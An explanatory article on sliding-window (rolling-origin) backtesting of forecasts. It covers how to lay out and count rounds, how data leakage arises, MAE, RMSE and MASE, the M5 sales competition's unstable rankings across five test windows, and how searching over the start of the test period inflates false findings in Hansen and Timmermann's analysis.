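# Sliding-window backtesting of time-series forecasts: choosing the windows and reading the spread of errors across rounds

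## How a sliding-window backtest is laid out

A sliding-window backtest tests a forecasting method on past data. The forecaster fits the method to one stretch, or window, of a time series (a sequence of measurements in time order, such as monthly sales), forecasts the window that comes next, and compares the forecasts with what happened. Both windows then move forward and the process repeats until the series runs out. This produces one error for each position of the windows. Forecasters use these errors to choose between methods and to estimate how large the chosen method's errors will be. The average and variation of the errors both depend on how the forecaster places the windows.

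### Why the test data must come after the training data

A model's fit to its training data is a poor guide to its accuracy, because a flexible model also fits the random quirks of that sample. Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, traces this warning to Larson in 1931. The usual remedy in machine learning is k-fold cross-validation. The analyst shuffles the observations, splits them into k equal groups, trains the model on all but one, measures the error on the remaining group, and repeats this until every group has served once as test data. This uses every observation for both training and testing, but the theory behind it assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same distribution.

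Months in a time series rarely satisfy that assumption. Suppose an analyst shuffles 60 months and deals them into five groups of twelve. When month 30 falls in the test group, months 29 and 31 are both in the training data about two-thirds of the time, and at least one of them is there 97% of the time. Estimating month 30 then means filling a gap between known months, which is much easier than forecasting it from month 29 and earlier. The course text *Model evaluation via Out-of-Sample (OOS)* similarly points out that a random sample of days from a year of stock returns will include some from every month, so the fitted model already reflects roughly how the stock did in each month, and no investor could reproduce its accuracy on the remaining days.

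A forecaster has only past data to work with, so all the training data in a backtest must precede all the test data. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) explain in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* that shuffling can be harmless in one special case, when the series is stationary and the model uses only the series's own recent values and captures their pattern well.

Autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with its own earlier values, is one of two properties that determine how much the order of a series matters. Noon temperature is strongly autocorrelated, since the day after a warm day is usually warm too. Autocorrelation makes forecasting possible, but it also means neighbouring observations partly repeat each other, so a hundred of them carry less information than a hundred independent ones.

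A series is stationary when its statistical behaviour does not change over time. In the common, weak sense, which Singh, Ogunfunmi and Das (2026) set out in *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics*, the mean is constant, the variance is finite, and the covariance between values at two times depends only on the gap between those times. The strong sense requires the joint distribution of any stretch of the series to be the same wherever in time the stretch lies. A commuter's daily wait for the same bus is roughly stationary until the timetable changes, after which last year's waits are little help in predicting next week's. Trends, seasons, changing variance and sudden breaks all make a series non-stationary, and most series of practical interest have at least one of them.

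### Rounds, windows and how to count them

A round is one training window, on which the forecaster fits the model, together with the test window that follows it. The forecast origin is the last moment whose data the forecaster may use in that round. In the simplest layout, it is the final observation of the training window. The forecaster scores the forecasts on the test window, which comes after the origin. The horizon is how many time steps ahead of the origin a forecast reaches, so a test window of six months normally holds forecasts at horizons of one to six months. The step is how far the origin moves forward from one round to the next.

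A sliding window keeps a fixed length and drops its oldest data as it moves. Econometricians usually call it a rolling window. An expanding window, or recursive scheme, keeps all past data and grows each round. Swanson and White (1997), quoted by Schnaubelt, argued for rolling windows because they discard older, less relevant observations. Expanding windows suit short series because they discard no data, and *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasts, uses one partly for that reason. A forecaster can also start with an expanding window and switch to a sliding one once it is long enough. The length needed depends on how fast the series changes.

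Some designs leave a gap between the training and test windows, a few observations that belong to neither. The gap is needed when a single training example spans several time steps. Suppose a model predicts how much a share price will fluctuate over the coming ten days. The last training example contains prices from up to ten days after its date, so it would overlap with a test window that opened the next morning. A ten-day gap removes the overlap. Financial writers call the gap a purge or an embargo. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) sensibly requires the analyst to fix its length before the evaluation and never tune it.

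Let n be the length of the series, w the length of the training window, g the gap, H the length of the test window and s the step. Round number k trains on observations (k − 1)s + 1 to (k − 1)s + w, and its test window ends at observation (k − 1)s + w + g + H. That last observation must not lie beyond n, which gives the number of rounds:

K = floor((n − w − g − H) / s) + 1

where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. The formula also holds for an expanding window if w is the length of the first training window.

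With 60 months of data, a 36-month training window, a 6-month test window and no gap, a step of 6 months gives K = floor(18/6) + 1 = 4 rounds.

| Round | Sliding training window | Expanding training window | Test window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | months 1–36 | months 1–36 | months 37–42 |
| 2 | months 7–42 | months 1–42 | months 43–48 |
| 3 | months 13–48 | months 1–48 | months 49–54 |
| 4 | months 19–54 | months 1–54 | months 55–60 |

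Together, the four test windows cover each month from 37 to 60 once. With a step of 1, the same data yield K = 18 + 1 = 19 rounds, whose test windows run from months 37–42 to months 55–60. Those rounds contain 114 forecasts but cover only 24 distinct months, and every month from 42 to 55 appears in six test windows. Neighbouring rounds share 35 of their 36 training months and five of their six test months, so the extra rounds add much less information than the same number of independent rounds would.

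When the series is short, a small change to the layout can lose a round. With a step of 6, a gap of one month reduces the number of rounds to floor(17/6) + 1 = 3 and leaves months 56 to 60 unused. A forecaster who cares most about recent performance would then do better to count the windows backwards from the end of the series. Another way to get more from a short series is to let the last test windows shrink. Svetunkov's *Rolling Origin* uses a series of 25 observations and a horizon of three steps. Eight origins starting at observation 15 give eight complete test windows, as the formula predicts. Starting at observation 17 adds two observations to the first fit and still gives eight origins, but the last two test windows are incomplete, so there are eight forecasts one step ahead, seven two steps ahead and six three steps ahead.

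Published designs vary widely. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) uses training windows of 252 trading days (about a year), test windows of 63 days and a step of 63 days, so its test windows never overlap, and it obtains 34 rounds from ten years of data. Singh and colleagues, who forecast United States Treasury yields from 47 years of daily data, train on 1,044 business days, forecast 15 days and use a step of 5, so each test window shares ten of its fifteen days with the next. Software settings can count the observations skipped between rounds, which is one fewer than the step. The vignette *Expanding window approach*, for example, obtains non-overlapping test windows of 18 months by setting the skip to 17 observations, which is a step of 18.

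### From single errors to an average over rounds

The error e of a single forecast is the observed value minus the forecast value. Two measures summarise the H errors of a test window:

Mean absolute error: MAE = (1/H) Σ |e|

Root mean squared error: RMSE = √((1/H) Σ e²)

where Σ stands for the sum over the window. Suppose that a shop's six monthly forecasts miss by 2, −1, 3, 0, −4 and 2 thousand units. The MAE is 12/6 = 2 and the RMSE is √(34/6), or about 2.4. If the miss of −4 had been −10, the MAE would have risen to 3 and the RMSE to 4.4, because squaring gives large misses more weight. The choice also affects which forecast comes out best. As Hewamalage and colleagues note, squared errors favour forecasts of the mean and absolute errors favour forecasts of the median, and the two differ whenever the data are skewed.

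Both measures carry the units of the series, so an MAE of 2 may be excellent for one product and poor for another. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed dividing by the error of the naive forecast, which repeats the last known value. Dividing the MAE by the average absolute change between consecutive observations in the training window gives the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). If the shop's sales changed by 4 thousand units from month to month on average, an MAE of 2 thousand becomes a MASE of 0.5, meaning the errors are about half as large as those of one-step naive forecasts on the training data. Because the comparison is with one-step forecasts, a MASE above 1 at a horizon of six months does not necessarily mean that the method is worse than a naive forecast six months ahead.

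The round error is the average error over one test window, by the forecaster's chosen measure, and the backtest's headline figure is the mean of the round errors. If the four rounds in the table have MAEs of 2.0, 2.5, 1.5 and 6.0, their mean is 3.0, which is not close to any of them. The spread of the round errors is therefore worth reporting too, as a standard deviation (here about 2.0), as a range (1.5 to 6.0) or, when there are few rounds, as the full list. Many analysts also compute what may be called the naive interval, which is the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of rounds. With a multiple of 2, that gives 3.0 ± 2.0. Dividing by the square root assumes that the rounds are independent, but rounds from one autocorrelated series with shared training data are not.

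RMSE can be averaged across rounds or computed from all the errors pooled together, and the results can differ. Two rounds of equal length with RMSEs of 1 and 7 have a mean RMSE of 4 but a pooled RMSE of 5. Singh and colleagues average the scores of the separate windows. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), a comparison of six models for Canadian unemployment and inflation, pools the errors from all evaluation dates for which every model has a forecast. Either method is defensible, but their results are not comparable with each other. With MAE and test windows of equal length, both methods give the same result.

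### Sliding simulation, Tashman's choices and today's names

Armstrong and Grohman gave one of the first descriptions of testing from a moving origin in 1972. The word "sliding" entered the literature with Makridakis (1990), in *Sliding simulation*, who used the procedure to select forecasting methods as well as evaluate them. He proposed running several methods in parallel and choosing among them by their accuracy on data outside the training sample. The choice was made separately for each horizon, so one method might forecast next month and another next year. On 111 series from the M-Competition, a large contest between forecasting methods in the early 1980s, this approach beat the contest's best single method by a large margin. "Sliding" refers to the movement of the origin, and Schnaubelt credits Makridakis with the first use of a growing training window in time-series forecasting.

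Ten years later Tashman (2000), in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, complained that researchers had argued at length about error measures and hardly at all about how to set up the test, which made studies hard to replicate or compare. The review set out the choices that any such test involves:

- The origin can stay fixed, which gives a single round, or roll forward.
- When new data arrive, the forecaster can update the model, feeding in the new values while leaving its coefficients alone, or refit it (Tashman's word is "recalibrate").
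- The training window can keep a fixed length or expand.
- The test can cover one period or several.

Tashman recommended that tests on individual series use rolling origins, refitting and multiple test periods, and found that few forecasting programs at the time implemented such tests adequately. A single origin is risky because an outlier or a sudden shift in level just after it can make a poor model look better than a good one.

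The difference between updating and refitting is easiest to see when test windows are long. In *Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026), a study of stock volatility, each of the five test windows lasts about 1,034 days, while the sliding training window holds 252. The models' inputs change every day, but their parameters stay fixed within each test window. The Canadian study refits its tree-based models at every monthly step but its neural networks only every three months, because neural networks take longer to train.

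The method goes by several names. Statisticians tend to call it rolling-origin evaluation or time-series cross-validation, and people in finance call it walk-forward testing. Schnaubelt uses "forward validation" for every scheme that keeps the test data later than the training data. "Prequential" comes from research on data streams, where each observation is used first to test the model and then to train it, as *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019) describes. The same name can refer to different designs. Schnaubelt's "rolling-origin" scheme scores every round on all the remaining data, whereas most authors use the term for test windows of constant length, so it is safer to look for w, H, s and g than to rely on the name.

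### Copying the real use of the forecast

The most general principle for setting these quantities comes from *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001), which recommends testing a method in the situation where people will use it. This is straightforward for the horizon. A shop that must order stock three months ahead needs to know the errors of three-month forecasts, and an excellent record at one month is little help to it.

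Reproducing the information that was available at the time is harder, because statistical offices publish figures late and then revise them. Singh and colleagues recount a criticism of an earlier study of bond returns, which used macroeconomic data for a given month even though the figures might appear as much as two months later. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* uses outside series only with their real publication lags, and drops a series if no record exists of the values as first published. In each round, *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) rebuilds the data as they stood at the origin, fits the model, freezes the forecast, and scores it only after the target figure becomes available. Office hours can matter too, because a "day-ahead" model that needs summary statistics for the whole of today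 cannot run before midnight. If the staff who rely on it work from nine to five, it is in effect a same-day model.

Preparing the data can also let in information from the future. Hewamalage and colleagues simulated a random walk, a series in which each value is the last one plus unpredictable noise, so no method that uses only past data can beat the naive forecast except by luck. Their model split the series into fast and slow components and forecast each one separately. When they split the whole series once, the model's RMSE across 50 origins and a horizon of 20 steps was 3.12, against 3.46 for the naive forecast, an advantage just short of statistical significance. When they split each training window separately, as a real forecaster would have to, the RMSE was 5.65.

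Mistakes in the test window can be just as serious. *Matrix-Aware Proper Scoring Rules and Significance Testing for Correlation and Covariance Forecasts* (2026) describes a bug in an earlier evaluation of correlation forecasts. The program computed the "realized" correlation from a window that ended near the origin, instead of one that started strictly after it. As a result, a forecast that repeated recent values looked decisively better than a genuine model. Correcting the window reversed the finding.

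The same care applies to a method that learns from its own past errors, for instance to correct a bias or set the width of a prediction interval, because an error is known only once the outcome is. In the *conformalForecast* software (Wang and Girolimetto, 2026), a forecast made at origin j for h steps ahead can contribute to calibration only from time j + h onwards. In the 60-month example, a forecaster at month 48 can therefore use the errors of six-month-ahead forecasts only if those forecasts were made at month 42 or earlier.

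## The M5 sales competition: the same models in five test months

The M5 forecasting competition, held in 2020, ranked entrants by their errors in a single test window, a design Tashman had advised against twenty years earlier. It was the fifth in the series that began with the M-Competition. Its organisers, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), report in *The M5 Accuracy competition* that 5,507 teams entered on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. Walmart supplied daily unit sales of 3,049 products in ten American stores from January 2011 to June 2016, along with prices and a calendar of special events.

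Each of the 30,490 most detailed series covered one product in one store. The organisers summed these in eleven other ways, for example by product across all stores, by department within each store and by state, up to a single series for total sales. This gave twelve levels and 42,840 series in all. Teams submitted forecasts only for the product-store series, and the organisers added them up to get the rest.

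Until the end of May 2020, teams could submit forecasts for days 1,914 to 1,941 of the data (25 April to 22 May 2016) and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The organisers then released the sales for those days and asked for forecasts of days 1,942 to 1,969 (23 May to 19 June 2016), without feedback. Scores on those 28 days made up the private leaderboard, which alone decided the prizes. The organisers had picked the test period at random, on condition that more than five years of training data came before it and that the validation and test periods contained at least two special events.

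### How the M5 scored a forecast

For each series, the organisers computed the root mean squared scaled error:

RMSSE = √(mean squared forecast error over the 28 days / mean squared day-to-day change in the training data)

This measure is the MASE with squared errors instead of absolute ones. The organisers chose squared errors because many of the series are mostly zeros, and with absolute errors, forecasts close to zero would have scored well even for products that sell occasionally.

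The contest's main measure, the WRMSSE, is a weighted average of these scores. Within a level, each series is weighted by its dollar sales over the last 28 days of the training data, and the twelve levels count equally. The single series for total sales therefore has as much weight as all 30,490 product-store series together. The nine upper levels, from total sales down to departments within stores, contain 154 series but make up three-quarters of the score.

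So a team could forecast most individual series better than its rivals and still lose. Makridakis and colleagues also ranked the top 50 teams on each series separately and averaged the ranks. The winner came 13th on that measure and the runner-up 47th. On the official measure, the winner scored 0.520 and the fiftieth team 0.576, compared with about 0.67 for the best of the organisers' standard benchmarks.

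### Five windows instead of one

Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, checked whether the kind of model that won would also have done well in other months. They scored five models on five consecutive 28-day windows covering days 1,830 to 1,969, which run from 1 February to 19 June 2016. The last two windows are those of the public and private leaderboards. Three of the models used LightGBM, the software behind most of the leading entries, which builds a forecast from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the ones before it:

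- The recursive bottom-up model forecasts each product in each store one day ahead, treats that forecast as if it were an observed sale, and repeats this until it reaches day 28. Summing the forecasts gives the upper levels.
- The non-recursive bottom-up model forecasts all 28 days directly, without using recent sales that would be unknown for the later days. It also sums its forecasts upwards.
- The middle-out model forecasts the 70 series for departments within stores. It sums these to get the higher levels, and divides them among products according to each product's share of the previous four weeks' sales.

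The other two models were linear regressions with a separate fit for each series, and both had higher average errors than the LightGBM models. These are the LightGBM models' WRMSSE scores over all twelve levels, with the means and standard deviations that follow from them:

| Test window (2016) | Recursive | Non-recursive | Middle-out | Middle-out minus non-recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Feb – 28 Feb | 0.597 | 0.680 | 0.534 | −0.146 |
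| 29 Feb – 27 Mar | 0.669 | 0.683 | 0.631 | −0.052 |
| 28 Mar – 24 Apr | 0.658 | 0.515 | 0.509 | −0.006 |
| 25 Apr – 22 May (public) | 0.477 | 0.652 | 0.576 | −0.076 |
| 23 May – 19 Jun (private) | 0.660 | 0.510 | 0.567 | +0.057 |
| Mean | 0.612 | 0.608 | 0.563 | −0.045 |
| Standard deviation | 0.081 | 0.088 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

The recursive model beat the non-recursive one by 0.175 on the public leaderboard window but lost to it by 0.150 over the next four weeks. A team that had chosen between them on the public window would have submitted the recursive model and scored 0.660, barely better than the best benchmark. The non-recursive model would have scored 0.510 and beaten the contest winner. Its score moved by 0.142 between the two windows, two and a half times the gap in score between first and fiftieth place.

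The team that finished fourth used a variant of the non-recursive model. Its scores on the same five windows, in chronological order, were 0.630, 0.656, 0.509, 0.613 and 0.535. According to Ma and Fildes, the team was very surprised by its rank because the method had done poorly in the earlier windows. But the final score was not unusual for the method. The first four scores have a mean of 0.602 and a standard deviation of 0.064, so 0.535 is about one standard deviation below the mean, and the method had already done better in the third window.

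Many teams had the opposite experience. Makridakis and colleagues found that 415 teams beat the best benchmark with the submission they chose, and that 672 would have beaten it with their best submission. They attributed the difference to misleading validation scores. Ma and Fildes concluded that the final ranking was "somewhat of a lottery", and recommended that future contests score entries on several rolling test windows. The next contest in the series used repeated rounds, with twelve submission points (*The M6 forecasting competition*, 2023).

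### Why the totals swing and the products do not

The instability comes almost entirely from the upper levels, as the scores at the two ends of the hierarchy show:

| Window starting | Product-store: recursive | Product-store: non-recursive | Product-store: middle-out | Total: recursive | Total: non-recursive | Total: middle-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Feb | 0.817 | 0.827 | 0.819 | 0.400 | 0.561 | 0.298 |
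| 29 Feb | 0.824 | 0.852 | 0.853 | 0.558 | 0.550 | 0.410 |
| 28 Mar | 0.845 | 0.867 | 0.875 | 0.589 | 0.238 | 0.220 |
| 25 Apr | 0.814 | 0.835 | 0.842 | 0.213 | 0.565 | 0.368 |
| 23 May | 0.867 | 0.872 | 0.885 | 0.537 | 0.188 | 0.277 |

For individual products in individual stores, the recursive model ranked first in all five windows, and the order changed only in February, when the middle-out model narrowly took second place. For total sales, the non-recursive model's error was three times as large in one window as in the next.

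The arithmetic of sums explains how both can be true of the same forecasts. If e₁ to e_N are the errors for N products, the variance of the error in their total is

Var(Σ eᵢ) = Σ Var(eᵢ) + Σ Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ)

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different products. Take 100 products whose errors each have a variance of 1. If the errors are independent, the total has a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If every pair has a correlation of just 0.05, the second sum adds 100 × 99 × 0.05 = 495, and the standard deviation rises to about 24. The product-level scores would be identical in the two cases.

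Training a bottom-up model reduces the first sum but does not account for the second. Ma and Fildes suggest that events such as extreme weather, which move the sales of many products at once, change the correlations from month to month. They measured the average correlation between pairs of errors. The recursive model had the lowest in the public window but the highest at most of the upper levels in the private window. Over all five windows, the middle-out model had the lowest. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it does not explain why the recursive and non-recursive models, trained on the same data, so often went wrong in opposite months.

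The middle-out model avoids much of the problem by forecasting sums directly, but it loses some detail about individual products. Ma and Fildes also tried a hybrid that used middle-out forecasts for the nine upper levels and recursive bottom-up forecasts for the three lower ones, then adjusted the forecasts so that the levels added up. The hybrid beat the plain middle-out model in all five windows, though never by more than 0.010.

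### What a standard deviation mixes together

A model's errors vary across rounds because some periods are hard for every model and because some models are erratic. The standard deviation of one model's scores combines both effects, so separating them requires scoring at least one other model on the same windows.

In the first table, all three models had their worst score in the window from 29 February to 27 March, which suggests a difficult month. The window ended on Easter Sunday, but the scores don't show whether that was the cause. The following window was easier, and the non-recursive model, the middle-out model and both linear regressions improved sharply. The recursive model went only from 0.669 to 0.658, so its poor score in that window was due to the model rather than the month.

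Subtracting the average score of the three LightGBM models in each window removes most of what the models have in common, which gives a rough measure of each model's own instability. The standard deviation falls from 0.046 to 0.031 for the middle-out model, from 0.088 to 0.069 for the non-recursive model, and only from 0.081 to 0.076 for the recursive one. Most of the spread of the bottom-up models therefore reflects instability. The true share is somewhat larger, because each model's own score makes up a third of the average subtracted from it.

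The recursive and non-recursive models have similar mean scores, 0.612 and 0.608, but their scores have a correlation of about −0.4 across the windows, so one tended to do well when the other did badly. Averaging the forecasts of such models should make the score vary less from window to window.

The M5's winner, a student named YeonJun Im, tuned the models on the last four 28-day windows before the test, looked at the standard deviation of the errors as well as their mean, and averaged recursive and non-recursive models. Ma and Fildes reran Im's code on their five windows. The combination had a mean error of 0.584 and a standard deviation of 0.060. Its errors varied less than those of either bottom-up model in the first table, but it was less accurate than the middle-out model in four of the five windows. One of its components, a set of recursive models fitted separately to each department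 in each store, did slightly better alone, with a mean of 0.577 and a standard deviation of 0.030.

### Comparing two models round by round

Since hard periods affect every model, the fair comparison is the difference between two models in the same round. The product-store scores show how much this can matter. The recursive model has a mean of 0.833 and a standard deviation of 0.022, and the non-recursive model has 0.851 and 0.020. The gap between the means, 0.017, is smaller than either spread, and an analyst who looked only at these summaries might dismiss it. Yet the recursive model won every time. The five differences have a mean of −0.017 and a standard deviation of 0.009. The general rule is

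Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

so the more two models' errors rise and fall together, the more precise the paired comparison becomes. When they move in opposite directions, as the bottom-up models' overall scores do, the differences vary more than either model's scores. Across all twelve levels, the recursive and non-recursive models differ by 0.004 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.142.

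The comparison between the middle-out and non-recursive models is an intermediate case. The differences average −0.045 with a standard deviation of 0.076, compared with the 0.099 expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. The middle-out model scored better in four of the five windows, but February alone accounts for about two-thirds of its total advantage, and without February the mean difference shrinks to −0.019. The evidence favours the middle-out model but is not conclusive.

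Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026) compare models on the M5 data and three other retail data sets in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, using paired differences throughout. Within a window, they resample the products to see whether a model's advantage depends on a few of them. They also resample the windows, but warn that this test has little power with four to six windows and that neighbouring windows are not independent.

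### Ranks, the worst round and the order of the errors

Ranking the models within each month also removes the effect of that month's difficulty. Among the three LightGBM models, the middle-out model has an average rank of 1.4, the recursive model 2.2 and the non-recursive model 2.4. The middle-out model came second on both leaderboard windows, so it would have lost a contest decided on either one. Ranks leave out the size of the gaps, so its win by 0.006 in April counts as much as its win by 0.146 in February.

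The leading model often changes from one round to the next. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark that scores twelve forecasting models on newly arriving data, found that first place alternated among four of them over four consecutive weeks.

For a business that can survive ordinary errors but not a very large one, the worst round may matter more than the mean. The worst scores are 0.631 for the middle-out model, 0.669 for the recursive and 0.683 for the non-recursive, which are closer together than the standard deviations might suggest. One of the linear regressions ranged from 0.594 to 1.032, which is hard to tell from its mean of 0.813. The worst score so far is also a poor upper limit on future errors. If rounds were interchangeable, a sixth would have a one-in-six chance of being worse than all of the first five.

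The standard deviation also doesn't depend on the order of the rounds. If the errors in successive rounds are 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, the next one will probably be above their mean, but shuffling them would not change the standard deviation. In the M5 data, the product-store errors of all three LightGBM models were higher in the last window than in the first, with a dip in the public window. This could be the start of a drift in customers' behaviour away from the training data, or an ordinary seasonal change between winter and early summer. Five windows within five months are not enough to distinguish the two, because each season appears only once. Scoring the models on the same months of 2015 would help.

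### How stable was the ranking itself?

Whereas Ma and Fildes built their own models and followed them through time, Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, studied the forecasts that the leading teams had submitted. They proposed a measure called Rank Stability, which is the average similarity between the rankings that the same methods receive on comparable sets of data. They measured similarity with Spearman's correlation, the ordinary correlation applied to ranks. It is 1 when two rankings agree completely, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

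Researchers split the 30,490 product-store series at random into two halves, summed each half to form its own hierarchy, and ranked the teams on both, repeating this for 76 splits. With the M5's measure, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.29 for the top five teams and 0.56 for the top fifty. Even with more than 15,000 series in each half, from the same stores and the same 28 days, the order of the leading teams was not reliable.

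The ranking was even less consistent over time. Hewamalage and colleagues ranked the top fifty teams on the first 14 days of the test window and again on the last 14, and the correlation between the two rankings was −0.14, or practically no relation. At the product-store level alone, the correlation was 0.74. They note as a limitation that the first half contains only forecasts up to 14 days ahead and the second half only longer ones. Some teams may have been better at short horizons.

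They traced the instability to three features of the scoring:

- **Aggregation.** In the split-half test, the M5 measure had a stability of 0.93 at each of the three lowest levels and between 0.60 and 0.80 at the others. Combining the levels gave 0.56, lower than any level on its own, which suggests that different levels favour different teams.
- **Weighting by dollar sales.** This lets a few expensive or popular products dominate. Without the dollar weights, stability for the top five rose from 0.29 to 0.58.
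- **Scaling by past changes.** Measures that divide by the day-to-day changes in the training data were less stable than those that divide by sales in the test window, although the researchers caution that this may be particular to the M5.

If every series at every level counts equally, the ranking is almost perfectly stable, because the 30,490 product-store series outweigh the totals. But these totals are what head office cares about, and equal weighting nearly ignores them. In an experiment with only the top and bottom levels, giving total sales about 5% of the weight kept almost all of the bottom level's stability for the top fifty teams. A stable ranking can still be a poor one, since ranking methods alphabetically would be perfectly stable. Hewamalage and colleagues think the M5's broad conclusions, such as the strength of decision-tree methods, are likely to hold even though the exact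 order of the teams is unreliable.

A benchmark can also be unstable because it has few test windows. *QuitoBench* (2026) criticises GIFT-EVAL, another collection of forecasting tests, because at long horizons a series may have only one or two test windows, so the score depends on where they end. QuitoBench has between 79 and 1,489 windows per series, depending on the horizon and the sampling interval, but windows that close together overlap heavily.

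### What a small spread leaves open

The middle-out model's standard deviation of 0.046 comes from ten stores between February and June 2016. These five windows contain no Christmas, for example, and a small spread across calm periods shows only that the method works in calm periods. Iyer and Dabbeeru scored a LightGBM model and a neural network on four M5 windows from November 2015 to February 2016, and later on three windows from the following months. The LightGBM model's average WRMSSE was 0.697 in the winter windows and 0.618 in the later ones, while the neural network's was 0.709 and 0.595. Both models had larger errors in winter, when LightGBM did better, but the neural network did better in the later windows.

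Rounds that cover a whole year can address the seasonal problem, as *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) does with a 364-day test period for daily retail data. A year of rounds can still miss changes that happen less often, and it doesn't show how the models would perform for other shops. *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (2021) cautions that a contest's winning method may not be the best in every part of the contest's own data, and advises retailers to look at the series that resemble theirs.

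More rounds would make the average error more reliable, but we still couldn't tell from it which method will win the next window. *A Verifier from the Past* (2026) makes this point about choosing between versions of a forecast by their past errors, since the next window may belong to a different regime from the past ones. In Iyer and Dabbeeru's tuning runs, for example, the correlation across data sets between how much a change of settings helped on the tuning windows and how much it helped on the following window was 0.29 for the neural network and 0.05 for LightGBM.

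## US stock returns and inflation: where the test period begins

The M5 organisers based the final ranking on only the last 28 of 1,969 days. They could have tested over more windows, but each window added at the start of a backtest shortens the first training window. A forecaster with 60 months of data who makes one-month forecasts can start testing in month 13, with one year of initial training data and 48 test months, or in month 49, with four years of initial training data and 12 test months.

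Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, point out that researchers have no broadly accepted guidelines for choosing where the test period begins. Some economists train on the first 20 years of data, and others reserve the last 10 or 20 years for testing. One well-known study of stock returns from 1947 to 2005 reported results for test periods starting in 1965, 1976 and 2000, which are the last 70%, 50% and 10% of its data. Hansen and Timmermann showed that an analyst who tries several starting dates and reports the best one can easily find an improvement that isn't there.

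### The past mean against a forecast of zero

Their simplest case has a series that varies randomly around a constant but unknown mean. One method forecasts each value as the mean of all earlier values, so its training window expands by one observation per round. The other always forecasts zero. The analyst keeps a fraction ρ of the series for initial training, forecasts the rest one step ahead, and computes

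T = Σ [y² − (y − m)²] / σ²

where y is the observed value, m is the mean of the observations before it, σ² is the variance of the forecast errors, and the sum runs over the test period. T is positive when the past mean had the smaller total squared error.

Suppose the true mean is zero, so that no forecast can be better on average than zero. Hansen and Timmermann proved that in long series T then has the same distribution as

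√(1 − ρ) × (Z₁² − Z₂²) + log ρ

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent draws from the standard normal distribution and log is the natural logarithm.

The negative term log ρ reflects the error from estimating a mean that is really zero. The average of t observations has an expected squared error of σ²/t, so each forecast adds about 1/t to the past mean's total error after division by σ². With 1,000 observations and testing from the halfway point, these amounts add up to about log 2, or 0.69.

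The difference Z₁² − Z₂² represents luck, which is equally likely to favour either method. The factor √(1 − ρ) makes luck smaller when the test period is shorter, because there are fewer forecasts over which a gain or loss can build up. The formula gives these values for different starting points:

| Share kept for initial training (ρ) | Average of T | Standard deviation of T | Value that T exceeds 5% of the time |
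|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.30 | 1.90 | 0.72 |
| 25% | −1.39 | 1.73 | 1.38 |
| 50% | −0.69 | 1.41 | 1.56 |
| 75% | −0.29 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 90% | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

If the true mean is zero, an analyst who fixes ρ in advance and declares the past mean better whenever T exceeds the value in the last column will be wrong 5% of the time.

### The smallest p-value is not a p-value

The p-value of a test is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the new method as the one observed, if the method is no better. When there is no improvement, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it falls below 0.05 5% of the time.

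The smallest of several p-values falls below 0.05 whenever any one of them does, which happens more often. With two independent tests the probability is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, and with three it is about 14%. The p-values for different starting dates are not independent, since the test periods overlap, so trying hundreds of dates is much less harmful than running hundreds of independent tests. It still does a lot of damage. Hansen and Timmermann simulated 10,000 series with no real improvement and computed the p-value for every split between 10% and 90% of the data. They did this for models with one to five more coefficients than the benchmark:

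| Intended rate of false findings | Actual rate, one extra coefficient | Actual rate, five extra coefficients | Smallest p-value needed, one extra coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44.8% | 61.6% | 0.073 |
| 10% | 25.8% | 38.0% | 0.029 |
| 5% | 14.8% | 22.0% | 0.013 |
| 1% | 3.7% | 5.5% | 0.001 |

The last column gives their correction. An analyst who has tried every split can still use the smallest p-value, but must compare it with the smallest p-values found by trying every split with useless models. For a true 5% test with one extra coefficient, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.013.

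The correction also applies when the search is spread across researchers. If ten researchers each try one starting date and only those with successful results publish, the published p-values are too small. Trying several training-window lengths creates a similar problem.

### Why false findings come late and real ones early

Even searching only the splits between 80% and 90% of the data raises the rate of false findings from 5% to more than 10%. When the larger model is no better, the smallest p-value is more likely to come from these late splits than from any other part of the range.

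Moving the start of the test period changes the test data more when the start is late. In a series of 1,000 months, moving it from month 100 to month 200 shortens the test period from 900 months to 800, so most of the data stay the same. Moving it from month 800 to month 900 cuts the test period from 200 months to 100, which removes half the data. An analyst who searches among late starting points therefore gets several fairly separate chances of a lucky result.

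A real difference is easiest to detect when the test period starts early. If the true mean is not zero, the past mean gains a little accuracy on each forecast, and a longer test period accumulates more of these gains. After allowing for the random variation in T, the strength of the evidence is proportional to √(1 − ρ) times the length of the series. The factor √(1 − ρ) is 0.87 for a test that starts a quarter of the way through the series and 0.50 for one that starts three-quarters of the way through. In later work, Hansen and Timmermann calculated that choosing the later start reduces power, the ability to detect a real difference, as much as discarding 42% of the data.

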